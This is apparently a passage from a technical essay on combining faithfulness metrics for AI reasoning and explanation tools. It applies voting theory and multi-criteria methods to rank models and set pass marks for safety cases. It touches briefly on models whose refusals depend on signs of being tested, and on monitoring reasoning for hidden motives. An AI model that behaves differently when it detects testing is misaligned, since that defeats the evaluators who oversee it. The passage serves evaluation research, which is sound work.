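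Borda's verdict has a different weakness, shown in the last two rows of the table. Sonnet places five models between DeepSeek and Qwen, while the other two classifiers place none. Each of those five adds one point to DeepSeek's lead. If the developer removes them, Qwen wins 17 points to 16, even though neither model's faithfulness scores have changed. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the order of two candidates not depend on how any other candidate is ranked.

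There is a good case for independence as a condition on evidence, and not just on fairness to candidates, which would matter little here. Whether Qwen's reasoning is more faithful than DeepSeek's doesn't depend on whether someone also tested MiniMax. In Borda's favor, the number of models ranked between two others can suggest how far apart they are. Sonnet's ranking puts five models between DeepSeek and Qwen, and the gap is in fact wide: DeepSeek leads by 21.6 percentage points under Sonnet and trails by only 3.1 under the regex detector and 1.3 under the pipeline. But the developer can read those gaps directly from the table, and the number of models in between is an unreliable substitute, since five near-identical models could fit within half a point.

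Such reversals are common in practice. For each MMLU subject, Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models and averaged their ranks on accuracy, speed and answer length, which amounts to a Borda count. They then added one more model. This reversed the order of at least one pair of the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth before Llama 2 was added. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. After the addition, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

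Kemeny's rule can do the same when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose two metrics rank the tools A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 4 to 3, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 2. Kemeny's rule reverses the narrowest majority, A over B, and ranks the tools B, C, A. If C is removed, the rule ranks A above B.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule based on rankings avoids every problem of this kind. With metrics as the voters and tools as the candidates, his conditions are:

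- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings by the metrics.
- Ordering: the result is a complete and consistent ranking of the tools, with ties allowed but no cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if every metric ranks A above B, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B in the result depends only on how each metric orders A and B.
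- Non-dictatorship: there is no single metric whose ranking of one tool above another always settles their order in the result.

If there are at least three tools and at least two metrics, no rule can meet all five.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, gives a short proof of a closely related result that shows how the conditions conflict. The proof also assumes that the rule treats every pair of tools alike, which Arrow's theorem does not need. Suppose a rule meets the first four conditions, the metrics are numbered, and every metric ranks tool T above tool S. By weak Pareto, the result also ranks T above S. Now suppose the metrics reverse their rankings of T and S one at a time, in numerical order. Once all of them rank S above T, the result must too, so one of these reversals must be the first to stop the result from ranking T above S. Call the metric responsible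 *d*.

The next step uses three tools, A, B and C. Metric *d* ranks C first, then B, then A. The metrics numbered below *d* put B at the top, and those numbered above *d* put B at the bottom. Each of these other metrics may rank A and C in either order.

Only the metrics before *d* rank B above C. This is the situation just before the decisive reversal, with B in the role of S, so the result places C above B. Metric *d* and all the metrics before it rank B above A. This is the situation just after the reversal, so the result places B at least level with A. To be consistent, the result must then place C above A. But *d* was the only metric that had to rank C above A, and by independence the position of B can't affect how the result orders A and C. So whenever *d* ranks C above A, the result does too, and *d* is a dictator.

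Every rule therefore fails at least one condition. Pairwise majority does not guarantee a consistent ranking, while Borda, the mean win rate and Kemeny's rule violate independence.

A dictator may be acceptable when combining metrics. If only one metric tests the claim in the safety case, the developer should rank the tools by that metric. But noise in the scores makes this risky. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, considers whether scientists could choose between theories by fit with the data alone, using simplicity only to break ties. He rejects the idea because real data contain errors, and a theory that fits them perfectly has fitted the errors too. Similarly, a dictatorial metric would decide between two tools on a difference of a thousandth, even though a difference that small could be noise.

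Treating small differences as ties and breaking them with a second metric can reintroduce cycles. Suppose tools A, B and C score 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58 on the main metric, any gap under 0.03 counts as a tie, and the second metric ranks them C, B, A. Then B beats A and C beats B on the second metric, while A beats C on the main one.

### Conditions that prevent cycles

Arrow's theorem covers voting rules that must work for every combination of rankings. If the metrics' rankings follow certain patterns, pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Gordienko and colleagues study three such patterns.

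Rankings are single-peaked if the tools can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks tools lower the further they lie on either side of its top-ranked tool. With an odd number of metrics, a majority winner then always exists. If the metrics are ordered from left to right by the positions of their top-ranked tools, the winner is the middle metric's top-ranked tool. Any tool to its left ranks below it on the middle metric and on every metric later in the order, which together make a majority. The same argument applies in reverse to tools on its right. On MMLU's questions about human ageing, accuracy, speed and answer length each ranked a different one of three models first, but the rankings were single-peaked, and GPT-4-0613 beat each of the others by two metrics to one.

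Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more tools can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one whole group above the other, though metrics may differ on which group is on top. Group-separability also guarantees a consistent majority when the number of metrics is odd. The remaining pattern is near-identity, where any two metrics rank at most one pair of tools differently.

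With three tools, rankings are single-peaked if at least one tool never comes last, and group-separable if at least one never comes in the middle. In the invented cycle, every tool comes last once and in the middle once, so the rankings fit neither pattern.

To see how often the patterns occur, Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of three to nine models with sets of three to six metrics. Over all subjects, the rankings were single-peaked in 69% of cases, group-separable in 77% and near-identical in 28%. Random rankings would have given 35%, 37% and 5%. The choice of metrics mattered a great deal. These are the percentages for sets of three metrics:

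| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority ranking consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98 | 99.77 | 100.00 |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39 | 88.33 | 99.94 |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79 | 53.61 | 80.84 |

The accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match the text of an answer, so they are close to duplicates. In the second row, two of them nearly always outvote the efficiency metric, just as the regex detector and the pipeline outvote Sonnet. A consistency of 99.94% is therefore not evidence that the verdict is good. Only the last row has three metrics that measure different things, and there majority voting fails to give a consistent ranking almost one time in five.

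The conditions held even less often in a collection of 80 OpenML datasets, where the metrics were accuracy, training time and prediction time for seven classification methods. Only four of the datasets met any of the conditions.

Faithfulness metrics are unlikely to do much better unless they rank the candidates almost identically. For 12 candidates, this requires a Kendall correlation of at least 0.97 between every two metrics. The regex detector and the pipeline disagree about only two pairs, and even that is too many. Klein and colleagues' rankings of tools for point clouds fall much further short, and some of them correlated negatively.

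Single-peaked rankings are easiest to imagine when the candidates are versions of one tool that differ in a single setting, such as circuits of increasing size. A sufficiency metric would usually favour the largest circuit, a penalty for unneeded components would favour the smallest, and a metric that balances the two would favour one in between. But different methods, such as gradients, LIME and attention weights, have no obvious order along a line.

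Young's table fails all three conditions. Among GPT-OSS, MiniMax and Qwen, each model comes last under one of the classifiers, so the rankings are not single-peaked. Among GPT-OSS, MiniMax and Step-3.5-Flash, each model comes in the middle once, so the rankings are not group-separable. Majority rule still gives a consistent ranking, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A developer whose rankings fail the conditions should check for cycles directly.

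The previous steps, choosing metrics that test different things and merging the duplicates, also remove the agreement that keeps majority voting consistent. Better metrics won't remove this tension. According to Gordienko and colleagues, Zhang and Hardt (2024) used Arrow's theorem to analyse multi-task benchmarks and found a related trade-off between diversity and stability. Borda's reversal on Young's table is a small example. If Sonnet had ranked Qwen directly below DeepSeek, Qwen would have won with or without the other models. The verdict is fragile because Sonnet's ranking differs so much from the other two, which is also the reason to include Sonnet.

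### Does the theorem apply to evidence?

Arrow wrote about people's preferences, and philosophers disagree about whether his result applies to evidence. The debate began with scientific theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists judge a theory by its accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there is no neutral algorithm for weighing these against one another, only many acceptable ones with no way to single one out. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories, and finds Arrow's conditions about as reasonable for theories as for elections. That would mean no acceptable algorithm exists.

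Stegenga (2011), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, applies the same argument to kinds of evidence, which are closer to metrics. In one of his examples, the rival hypotheses are that influenza spreads by direct contact, by large droplets or by fine airborne particles. Animal experiments, mathematical models, clinical experience and patterns of infection may favour different ones. He proves that no rule for combining such evidence can meet analogues of Arrow's conditions if it uses only the order in which each kind of evidence supports the hypotheses. He defends the restriction to order by arguing that scientists often can't put a precise number on how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis.

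That defence is weaker for faithfulness metrics, which do produce numbers. Okasha thinks the most promising way to escape the theorem is to use the information that rankings leave out. Rules based on the sizes of scores do this, but they need some way to compare scores across metrics.

Morreau disputes a different requirement of the theorem, that a rule handle every combination of rankings. He builds a small model of science with seven theories and two criteria, simplicity and fit with the data. If every ranking were possible, there would be more than two billion combinations. But the content of the theories determines which is simpler, so only one ranking by simplicity is possible. Some rankings by fit are also impossible, because a more specific theory can never fit the data better than a vaguer one that it implies. Datasets in the model are built from nine possible observations, which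 allows at most 511 combinations of rankings, too few for Arrow's theorem to apply.

Replying in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) accepts that he had overlooked this but denies that it removes the threat, since mathematicians have found many smaller domains on which the same impossibility holds. For the case where one criterion is fixed and the other varies freely, he knew of only a partial answer, from the economist John Weymark. If neither criterion allows ties, some rules meet Arrow's remaining conditions, but under every such rule, any three theories include at least one pair whose order a single criterion decides alone.

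Morreau himself shows how an impossibility can return. If a rule has to treat different sets of theories in the same way, the impossibility can arise when every pattern of rankings appears somewhere among those sets, even if individual theories cannot take every position. In his model, twelve theories and 52 possible datasets are enough for this to happen.

This last point matters most for a safety case, because a developer should fix the rule before seeing the results and will want to reuse it for new tools and models. Some combinations of rankings are impossible. For example, an attribution with an infidelity of zero over single removals also has a perfect correlation with their effects, so no other attribution can have a higher correlation. But the reversals that Shanklin and colleagues proved possible suggest that such limits rule out few combinations. The theorem therefore gives good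 reason not to expect one rule to work for every future comparison, though a developer can still find a consistent ranking in one particular table, as Young's data show.

Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, argues that combining evidence differs from social choice in relevant ways and that an impossibility theorem directs attention to irrelevant issues. He has a point, at least for metrics. A voting rule takes every ranking as given, so it matters more for a developer to check whether the metrics can recognise a faithful explanation than to choose between Borda and Kemeny.

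### Which rule for which verdict

Majority rule is a strong choice for deciding between two tools, because two options cannot form a cycle and there is no irrelevant alternative to affect the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority rule is the only rule for two options that always gives a result, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally and responds to changes in votes in the right direction. When the voters are metrics, treating them equally is reasonable only if the developer has merged duplicates and has no grounds for trusting one metric more than another.

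To choose one tool from several, the developer can look for a Condorcet winner, a tool that beats each of the others by majority. This doesn't require a full ranking, which often doesn't exist. On OpenML, majority voting gave a consistent ranking for 40 of the 80 datasets, and one method beat all the others on another 21. Where there is no single winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend the smallest group whose members each beat every candidate outside it. In 18 of the remaining 19 datasets, this shortlist was smaller than the full set. The developer can then choose from the shortlist by the metric that matters most for the claim.

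A winner is also more stable than a full ranking. When Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly redrew the MMLU questions at random, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%. The developer should run the same check on the prompts behind each metric, and should also test the result with each metric left out in turn. On Young's table, for example, Qwen no longer wins when the regex detector is left out.

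For a full ranking, the majority order is defensible if it has no cycles. If there are cycles, Kemeny's rule gives the ranking closest overall to the metrics' rankings. Borda and the mean win rate are acceptable for a leaderboard if its list of candidates was fixed in advance for reasons unrelated to the result. A safety case that cites a Borda ranking should include that list and report whether removing any candidate changes the order of the tools the case relies on.

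The most cautious option is to leave a pair unranked when the criteria conflict. Rodemann and Blocher (2024) do this in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, which compares methods for training neural networks by how good a result they reach and how quickly. One method ranks above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others. The result is a partial order, which meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness.

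On Young's table, this rule ranks 49 of the 66 pairs. It places DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale above ten of the other eleven models and leaves only its comparison with Qwen undecided. A reviewer can see that there are two serious candidates and that the classifiers rank them in different orders, which is a fairer account of the evidence than declaring either one the winner. Removing the five models between them or counting a metric twice does not change the result for this pair.

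With the partial order, a single bad metric can leave any pair of tools unranked. Adding metrics can only leave more pairs unranked, except that it can rank two tools that were tied on every earlier metric. The rule is therefore suitable for a few metrics that have passed their tests, but not for twenty unchecked ones.

The table below compares the rules on Young's data.

| Rule | Condition it gives up | Result with all three classifiers | Result without the regex detector |
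|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Consistent ranking | Qwen | Qwen and DeepSeek tie |
| Kemeny's rule | Independence | Qwen | Qwen and DeepSeek tie |
| Borda count, mean win rate | Independence | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| Partial order | Completeness | Qwen and DeepSeek unranked | Qwen and DeepSeek unranked |

Like any ranking, these results can't support a pass or fail verdict, because dividing every faithfulness rate in Young's table by ten wouldn't change any of the results.

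## Combining scores with weights and limits

The voting rules disagree on whether Qwen3.5-27B or DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale should rank higher, but the sizes of the score gaps can settle the choice. Qwen leads by 1.3 percentage points under the pipeline and trails by 21.6 under Sonnet. With the regex detector left out as a near-duplicate, Qwen ranks higher only if one pipeline point counts for more than about 17 Sonnet points. Few reviewers would accept that weighting, so the developer can rank DeepSeek higher without choosing exact weights.

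This reasoning assumes that a point on one metric can be traded for points on another. That is fairly easy to assume for three classifiers that all report a percentage of the same cases, but much harder for most other faithfulness metrics.

### Which scores can be compared

For each of the three invented tools whose rankings formed a majority cycle, the simplest combined score is comprehensiveness minus the other two metrics, for which lower is better.

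| Tool | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Infidelity | Total, model scores as fractions | Total, model scores as percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −475 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.26 | −865 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −190 |

The same tools rank B, A, C with fractions and C, A, B with percentages. Writing 0.60 as 60% multiplies comprehensiveness and sufficiency by 100, but it multiplies infidelity by 10,000 because infidelity is a squared error.

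The economist Amartya Sen worked out in 1970 what a rule needs in order to avoid this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds for rules that use full numerical scores, so long as each voter's scale can be stretched and shifted separately from the others. Having numbers is therefore not enough. The impossibility disappears once some comparison between scales is meaningful, and different comparisons permit different rules:

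| What must be comparable across metrics | Example | Rule it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A gain of 0.10 on one metric is worth a gain of 0.02 on another | Adding scores |
| Levels | A tool does worse on one metric than on another | Ranking tools by their worst score |
| One fixed point | A score is above or below what random explanations get | Counting the metrics on which a tool falls below the point |

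Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call this kind of richer information the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem. They were writing about people's welfare, and Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, doubt that this solution carries over to the different dimensions of one concept. Two people's welfare is at least the same kind of thing, but asking whether someone is more courageous than honest seems nonsensical to them. Both situations occur among faithfulness metrics, since two estimates of the same specification measure the same kind of thing, while comprehensiveness and infidelity measure different things.

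Metrics can also differ in which comparisons their scores support. One may only rank tools, while another has a true zero, so one tool's error can meaningfully be called half of another's. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures. If the metrics fall into groups whose scores can't be compared with each other, any rule that meets conditions much like Arrow's and doesn't jump when scores change slightly must depend on only one group.

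They escape by rejecting one of the theorem's premises, building on an observation in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016). If every comprehensiveness score in a table doubles, either someone has changed the unit or the explanations have become twice as good. The standard theory cannot distinguish the two, so it requires a rule to treat a real improvement as if it were a change of unit. A rule that states its units doesn't have to do this. Suppose a developer decides that a gain of 0.10 in comprehensiveness offsets a loss of 0.035 in infidelity. If the model's outputs are written as percentages, the same rate is 10 for 350, because infidelity is a squared error, and the ranking of the tools stays the same.

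Weighted sums are therefore legitimate, but the scores alone can't supply the rate. Someone has to choose it and give reasons.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Rules that multiply and divide scores need no conversion rate between units. For example, dividing each tool's comprehensiveness by the product of its sufficiency and its infidelity gives 34 for A, 50 for B and 75 for C. Switching to percentages divides all three results by 10,000, so C stays first. In general, changing a metric's unit multiplies every tool's result by the same factor, so the order stays the same.

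Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, considered non-negative scores on metrics that each have a true zero but their own arbitrary unit. They proved that if a continuous rule ranks tools the same way whatever the units, and ranks one tool above another when it is better on every metric, the rule is a weighted geometric mean. This mean raises each score to a power that serves as its weight and multiplies the results. An arithmetic mean fails because changing the units can change its ranking.

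The geometric mean loses this advantage when scores can be negative. Comprehensiveness, for example, is negative whenever removing the rationale raises the model's score. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) proves that one metric must then determine every ranking. Suppose one tool scores 1 and −1 on two metrics and another scores 0 on both. If the rule ranks the first tool higher, it must also rank a tool that scores 0.001 and −1,000 above the tool with zeros, because changing each metric's units turns the first pair of scores into the second and leaves the zeros unchanged. Any gain on the first metric therefore outweighs any loss on the second. If the rule instead ranks the tool with zeros higher, the second metric overrides the first in the same way. The rest of the proof uses continuity to show that the same metric determines the result in every comparison.

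Zeros also cause ties. If two tools both score zero on one metric, both get a product of zero, even if one is far better on everything else. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* shows that no continuous rule unaffected by the metrics' units can avoid such ties. A developer who wants a geometric mean should therefore not use comprehensiveness itself, but scores that stay above zero and have a natural zero point, such as the share of prompts on which a tool's explanation beats a random one.

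### What a weight means

Most people who combine scores use a weighted sum. Its theory is multi-attribute value theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a standard textbook in 1976. The value of an option *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σ *w*ⱼ *v*ⱼ(*a*)

where *v*ⱼ(*a*) is the option's performance on criterion *j*, rescaled to run from 0 at the bottom of a stated range to 1 at the top, and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. The weight is the value of moving across the whole of that range. It is meaningless without the range, and people who assign weights by asking how important each metric is usually overlook this.

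Suppose comprehensiveness ranges from 0.20 to 0.60 and infidelity from 0.09 down to 0.02, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. A gain of 0.10 in comprehensiveness is a quarter of its range, so it adds 1/6 to the combined score. A drop of 0.035 in infidelity, half its range, also adds 1/6, which gives the exchange rate used above. If someone widens the comprehensiveness range to run from 0 to 0.80 but keeps the same weights, a gain of 0.10 is an eighth of the range and offsets a rise of only 0.0175 in infidelity. Keeping the original rate would require changing the weights from 2:1 to 4:1.

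A British government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), recommends a procedure called swing weighting. A group first identifies the criterion on which the difference between the best and worst options matters most, and gives that difference, or swing, a weight of 100. It then weights the other swings in proportion, so one that matters half as much gets 50. The guide warns against weights based on importance alone. Safety is very important in a family car, but if all the cars being considered are about equally safe, it should have little weight in choosing among them.

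This advice is sound for choosing between tools but misleading for deciding whether to approve one. Suppose a developer trains a model to depend on signs that it is being tested, and every candidate tool fails to detect that dependence. The swing on that metric is zero, so its weight is zero, and the weighted sum ranks the tools on the other metrics alone. The top-ranked tool may be the best candidate, but it cannot support the claim that refusals do not rely on feature X. The guide avoids this problem by rating options red, amber or green and discarding every red one before weighting. A developer can also set each metric's range from useless to good enough, instead of from the worst candidate to the best.

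A tool's faithfulness is a matter of fact, so if two metrics are noisy estimates of the same quantity, nobody's preferences should affect their weights. This differs from the house-buying examples in textbooks, where the weights express what the buyer wants. If the metrics' errors are independent and unbiased, the most precise average comes from weighting each metric in inverse proportion to the variance of its error, so standard errors of 0.02 and 0.04 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Preferences are relevant only when the metrics measure different things that the claim depends on to different degrees, and then the developer should derive the weights from the claim.

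### When adding is justified

Adding makes sense only if the worth of a gain on one metric does not depend on the score on another. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, states the exact requirement for two criteria, called the Reidemeister condition. Suppose a reviewer considers each of these trades exactly fair:

- Starting from 80 on the first metric and 50 on the second, lose 5 on the first and gain 10 on the second.
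- Starting from 40 and 50, lose 10 and gain 10.
- Starting from 80 and 10, lose 5 and gain 20.

Then the reviewer must also consider it a fair trade, starting from 40 and 10, to lose 10 on the first metric and gain 20 on the second. This follows if values add. The rises from 50 to 60 and from 10 to 30 are worth the same, because each is worth as much as the fall from 80 to 75. The fall from 40 to 30 is worth as much as the rise from 50 to 60, so it must also be worth as much as the rise from 10 to 30. Given some technical assumptions, a reviewer whose judgements always satisfy this condition can use a weighted sum.

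Morton's example of a failure is the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to value treatments. It multiplies years of life by their quality, because extending life by zero years is worth nothing, however good the patient's health would have been.

If the value of one metric depends on another, that is a reason not to add them. Suppose one tool gives an explanation for every prompt, and 30% of its explanations are faithful. Another gives an explanation for 60% of prompts, and 60% of those explanations are faithful. Averaging the two figures puts the first tool ahead, by 65 to 60. But multiplying them gives the share of all prompts that each tool explains faithfully, which is 30% for the first and 36% for the second.

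### A weak tool that changes the winner

Before adding, analysts often put each metric on a common scale by giving the worst candidate 0 and the best 1. This is called min-max scaling:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

It looks neutral, but it lets the list of candidates set the rate of exchange. Suppose three tools have these scores on two metrics, with equal weights and higher scores better:

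| Tool | Raw scores | Scaled scores, three tools | Mean | Scaled scores after adding D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.75 | 1, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.25, 1 | 0.625 | 0.625, 1 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.5, 0.3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.1, 0.45 | – | – | 0, 0.375 | 0.19 |

Tool D is worse than both A and B on both metrics, but including it moves B ahead of A. D's score of 0.1 doubles the range of the first metric from 0.4 to 0.8, which halves the value of A's lead on that metric from 0.75 to 0.375. The value of B's lead on the second metric stays at 0.5. Scaling by the range therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the Borda count does.

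Fixed reference points prevent the reversal. If both ranges run from 0 to 1 on the raw scales, A gets 0.70 and B gets 0.65, whether or not D is on the list. The choice of reference points still needs to be justified, because fixing the first metric's range at 0.1 to 0.9 and the second's at 0.3 to 0.7 would put B ahead regardless of which other tools are listed. For faithfulness metrics, the average score of random explanations is a natural bottom, and the score of an explanation known to be correct is a natural top. A tool that scores below random should get a negative number, because lowering the bottom of the range to fit it would again let one tool's presence change how the others rank.

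### TOPSIS and a test of weighted explainers

TOPSIS, one of the most popular methods for ranking options on several criteria, ranks them by distance instead of by a sum. It divides each metric's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares, applies the weights, and builds two imaginary tools, one with the best score on every metric and one with the worst. If *S*⁺ is a tool's distance from the imaginary best and *S*⁻ its distance from the imaginary worst, its closeness to the ideal is

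*S*⁻ / (*S*⁺ + *S*⁻)

and the highest value wins.

TOPSIS can also reverse a ranking when a tool is added, because its imaginary tools come from the candidates. With equal weights, A's closeness is 0.646 and B's is 0.640. Adding D widens A's lead, but adding a different weak tool, with scores of 0.45 and 0.05, puts B ahead by 0.754 to 0.735. In *Towards Explainable TOPSIS*, Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski (2023) note this weakness and remove it by properly choosing the minimum and maximum values for each criterion.

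Their formulas have another odd consequence. On fixed scales with equal weights, closeness depends only on the mean and spread of a tool's scores, and more spread pulls it towards 0.5. Uneven scores therefore lower the closeness of a tool with a mean above 0.5 and raise that of a tool with a mean below 0.5. For example, a tool that scores 0.6 and 0 gets 0.36, while one that scores 0.3 on both metrics gets 0.30. A safety reviewer would probably not want the tool with a zero to rank higher.

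Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, used such methods to weight explanation tools. For each prediction by a random forest, they scored the explanations from LIME, SHAP (which is based on Shapley values) and Anchor (which finds conditions that nearly guarantee the prediction). They scored complexity, stability and faithfulness, with equal weights. They then used TOPSIS, or a similar method called EDAS that measures distance from the average candidate, to turn each tool's three scores into a weight. With these weights, they merged the tools' feature rankings into a single explanation by taking a weighted sum.

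They tested this on three credit datasets and two health datasets. Their main aim was for the merged explanation to avoid the worst result on any metric, and it often did better. On German credit data with TOPSIS, its average rank among the four explanations was 1.6 for complexity, 2.4 for stability and 2.1 for faithfulness, which placed it first or second on each metric. The method can therefore produce a reasonable compromise between tools with different strengths.

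The evidence that the merged explanations are more faithful is weak. Chatterjee and colleagues judged them on the same three metrics that had set the weights, so a fault in a metric would affect both the method and its test. They also had no cases with a known correct explanation. On one credit dataset, PAKDD2010, the merged explanation tied for last on faithfulness when made with TOPSIS and came last when made with EDAS. Across five datasets and both methods, it was significantly more faithful than any of its components only once, when it beat Anchor or another single tool on the breast cancer data. Most comparisons used ten predictions, so the tests could have missed real differences.

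Its clearest wins were on complexity. But the complexity formula uses only feature ranks and gives the same score to any two rankings of the same features without ties, so the differences must come from how each method handles ties. With equal weights, complexity and stability also made up two thirds of the total, even though a simple, stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the model.

### When a good score should not make up for a bad one

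Weighted sums, geometric means and TOPSIS are compensatory, meaning a high score on one metric can make up for a low score on another. A worst-case rule instead ranks tools by their lowest score. The choice of rule greatly affects Qwen's rank in Young's data. The table shows the six models with the highest mean rates, with ranks among all twelve in brackets.

| Model | Mean of three | Geometric mean | Mean without regex | Worst case | Classifier with the lowest rate |
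|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.0 (1) | 93.9 (1) | 93.8 (1) | 89.9 (1) | Sonnet |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 88.2 (2) | 87.0 (3) | 83.6 (5) | 68.3 (6) | Sonnet |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 88.2 (3) | 87.7 (2) | 85.7 (3) | 75.3 (3) | Sonnet |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.1 (4) | 86.6 (4) | 84.8 (4) | 74.8 (4) | Sonnet |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.0 (5) | 85.7 (5) | 89.8 (2) | 78.4 (2) | Regex |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83.3 (6) | 82.9 (6) | 82.2 (6) | 73.1 (5) | Sonnet |

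DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale leads in every column, so the choice of rule doesn't matter for a developer who needs only the best model. Qwen comes second on the mean because two high scores, one of which partly duplicates the other, make up for a low one. Without the regex detector, Qwen falls to fifth. The geometric mean is only slightly stricter than the ordinary mean here, because it severely penalizes scores near zero but not scores like 68.3.

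A veto is a limit on one metric that no result on other metrics can offset. ELECTRE, a family of methods that the French researcher Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s, combines vetoes with weighted voting. One option outranks another if criteria with enough total weight rate it at least as good and no criterion rates it worse by more than a set amount. Suppose the three classifiers have equal weight, two are enough for a majority, and the veto threshold is ten points. Two classifiers rate Qwen above DeepSeek, but Sonnet rates it 21.6 points lower, so Qwen does not outrank DeepSeek. If gaps under five points count as equal, all three classifiers rate DeepSeek at least as good as Qwen, so DeepSeek outranks Qwen.

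ELECTRE's veto compares two candidates, so it can't reject a tool when all its rivals are just as bad. A safety case therefore needs absolute limits as well. These require only one meaningful point on each metric's scale, while a worst-case rule requires scores to be comparable across metrics, such as 0.3 on one and 0.4 on another.

Whether a high score on one metric can offset a low score on another should depend on how the metrics relate to the claim. If several metrics estimate the same quantity, a high estimate is evidence that a low one is mistaken, and averaging is right. If they test separate conditions that must all be true, a good result on one does not offset a failure on another.

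In the earlier example about feature X, the refusal score stayed the same when a tester removed either of two signs of a test, and fell by 0.70 when the tester removed both. Subtracting each fall from 1 gives scores of 1.00 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.65. This mean doesn't help a reviewer. The refusals depend on the signs, so the claim about feature X is false however well the model did on single removals. Running more single-removal tests would raise the mean, but the claim would still be false.

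Compensation is also hard to defend where one kind of failure could be catastrophic. If a tool works well on requests about fraud but poorly on requests about biological weapons, a reviewer who has to rule out help with weapons can't rely on its average score. The average is fine for choosing between two debugging tools, where a poor explanation wastes an engineer's afternoon.

### The noisiest metric

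The main objection to worst-case rules is that the least reliable metric tends to determine the verdict. Suppose a tool's true score is 0.80 on each of three metrics. Two of them measure it exactly, and the third is off by 0.15, too high half the time and too low the other half. The mean of the three is then 0.85 or 0.75 equally often, so it is right on average. The lowest score is 0.80 when the third metric errs upwards and 0.65 when it errs downwards, so it averages 0.725 and is never too high. Each additional noisy metric lowers this average further.

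Young's table contains a real case. The regex detector fails a model that acknowledges a hint in words its patterns don't cover. It gives Nemotron-Nano-9B 37.5%, far below the other two classifiers, so a worst-case rule ranks the model eleventh. Without the regex detector, Nemotron's worst score is 60.9% and it ranks ninth. The regex detector sets the lowest score for five of the twelve models. The pipeline never does, because it passes everything that the detector passes. (Worst-case rules do have the advantage that an exact copy of a metric changes nothing.)

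An error in one metric also matters more when failing that metric alone is enough to fail the model. If a developer sets a minimum of 70% under Sonnet, Qwen fails with 68.3%, even though the sampling error on its 1,308 cases is about 2.5 points either way. A larger sample would reduce that error but would not show whether Sonnet's stricter standard is right, which is the bigger problem.

The objection is a good reason to be strict about which metrics get a veto, but not to average everything. A metric should get a veto only if it tests a condition that the claim requires and has detected failures of that condition in cases with known answers. If there are several noisy estimates of one condition, the developer should average them and apply the limit to the average. The developer can then require every condition to meet its own limit. For feature X, this means averaging repeated measurements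 of the effect of removing all the signs together, and separately averaging measurements of the effect of removing them one at a time.

The wording of the claim may make it unnecessary to combine scores for Young's models. If a monitor only needs the reasoning to mention a hint, Sonnet's stricter standard is irrelevant, and failing it should not disqualify Qwen. If the reasoning has to present the hint as a reason for the answer, the regex detector and the pipeline test too little, and their high scores should not offset Qwen's low score from Sonnet.

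## Turning mixed results into a pass or fail

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best combined score under every rule that used the sizes of Young's scores, yet Sonnet labelled its reasoning unfaithful in about 91 of 899 cases. An engineer looking for bugs can tolerate one misleading explanation in ten, but a safety team that reads the reasoning to catch hidden motives might tolerate only one in a hundred. By that standard, even the best of the twelve models is unfit. A safety case therefore needs an absolute threshold based on what it claims, as well as a ranking.

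### Three, six or nine passes

Take a minimum faithfulness rate of 75% as an illustration. The number of models that pass depends on how many of the three classifiers have to agree:

| Pass mark | Pass on all three | Pass on at least two | Pass on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 75% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
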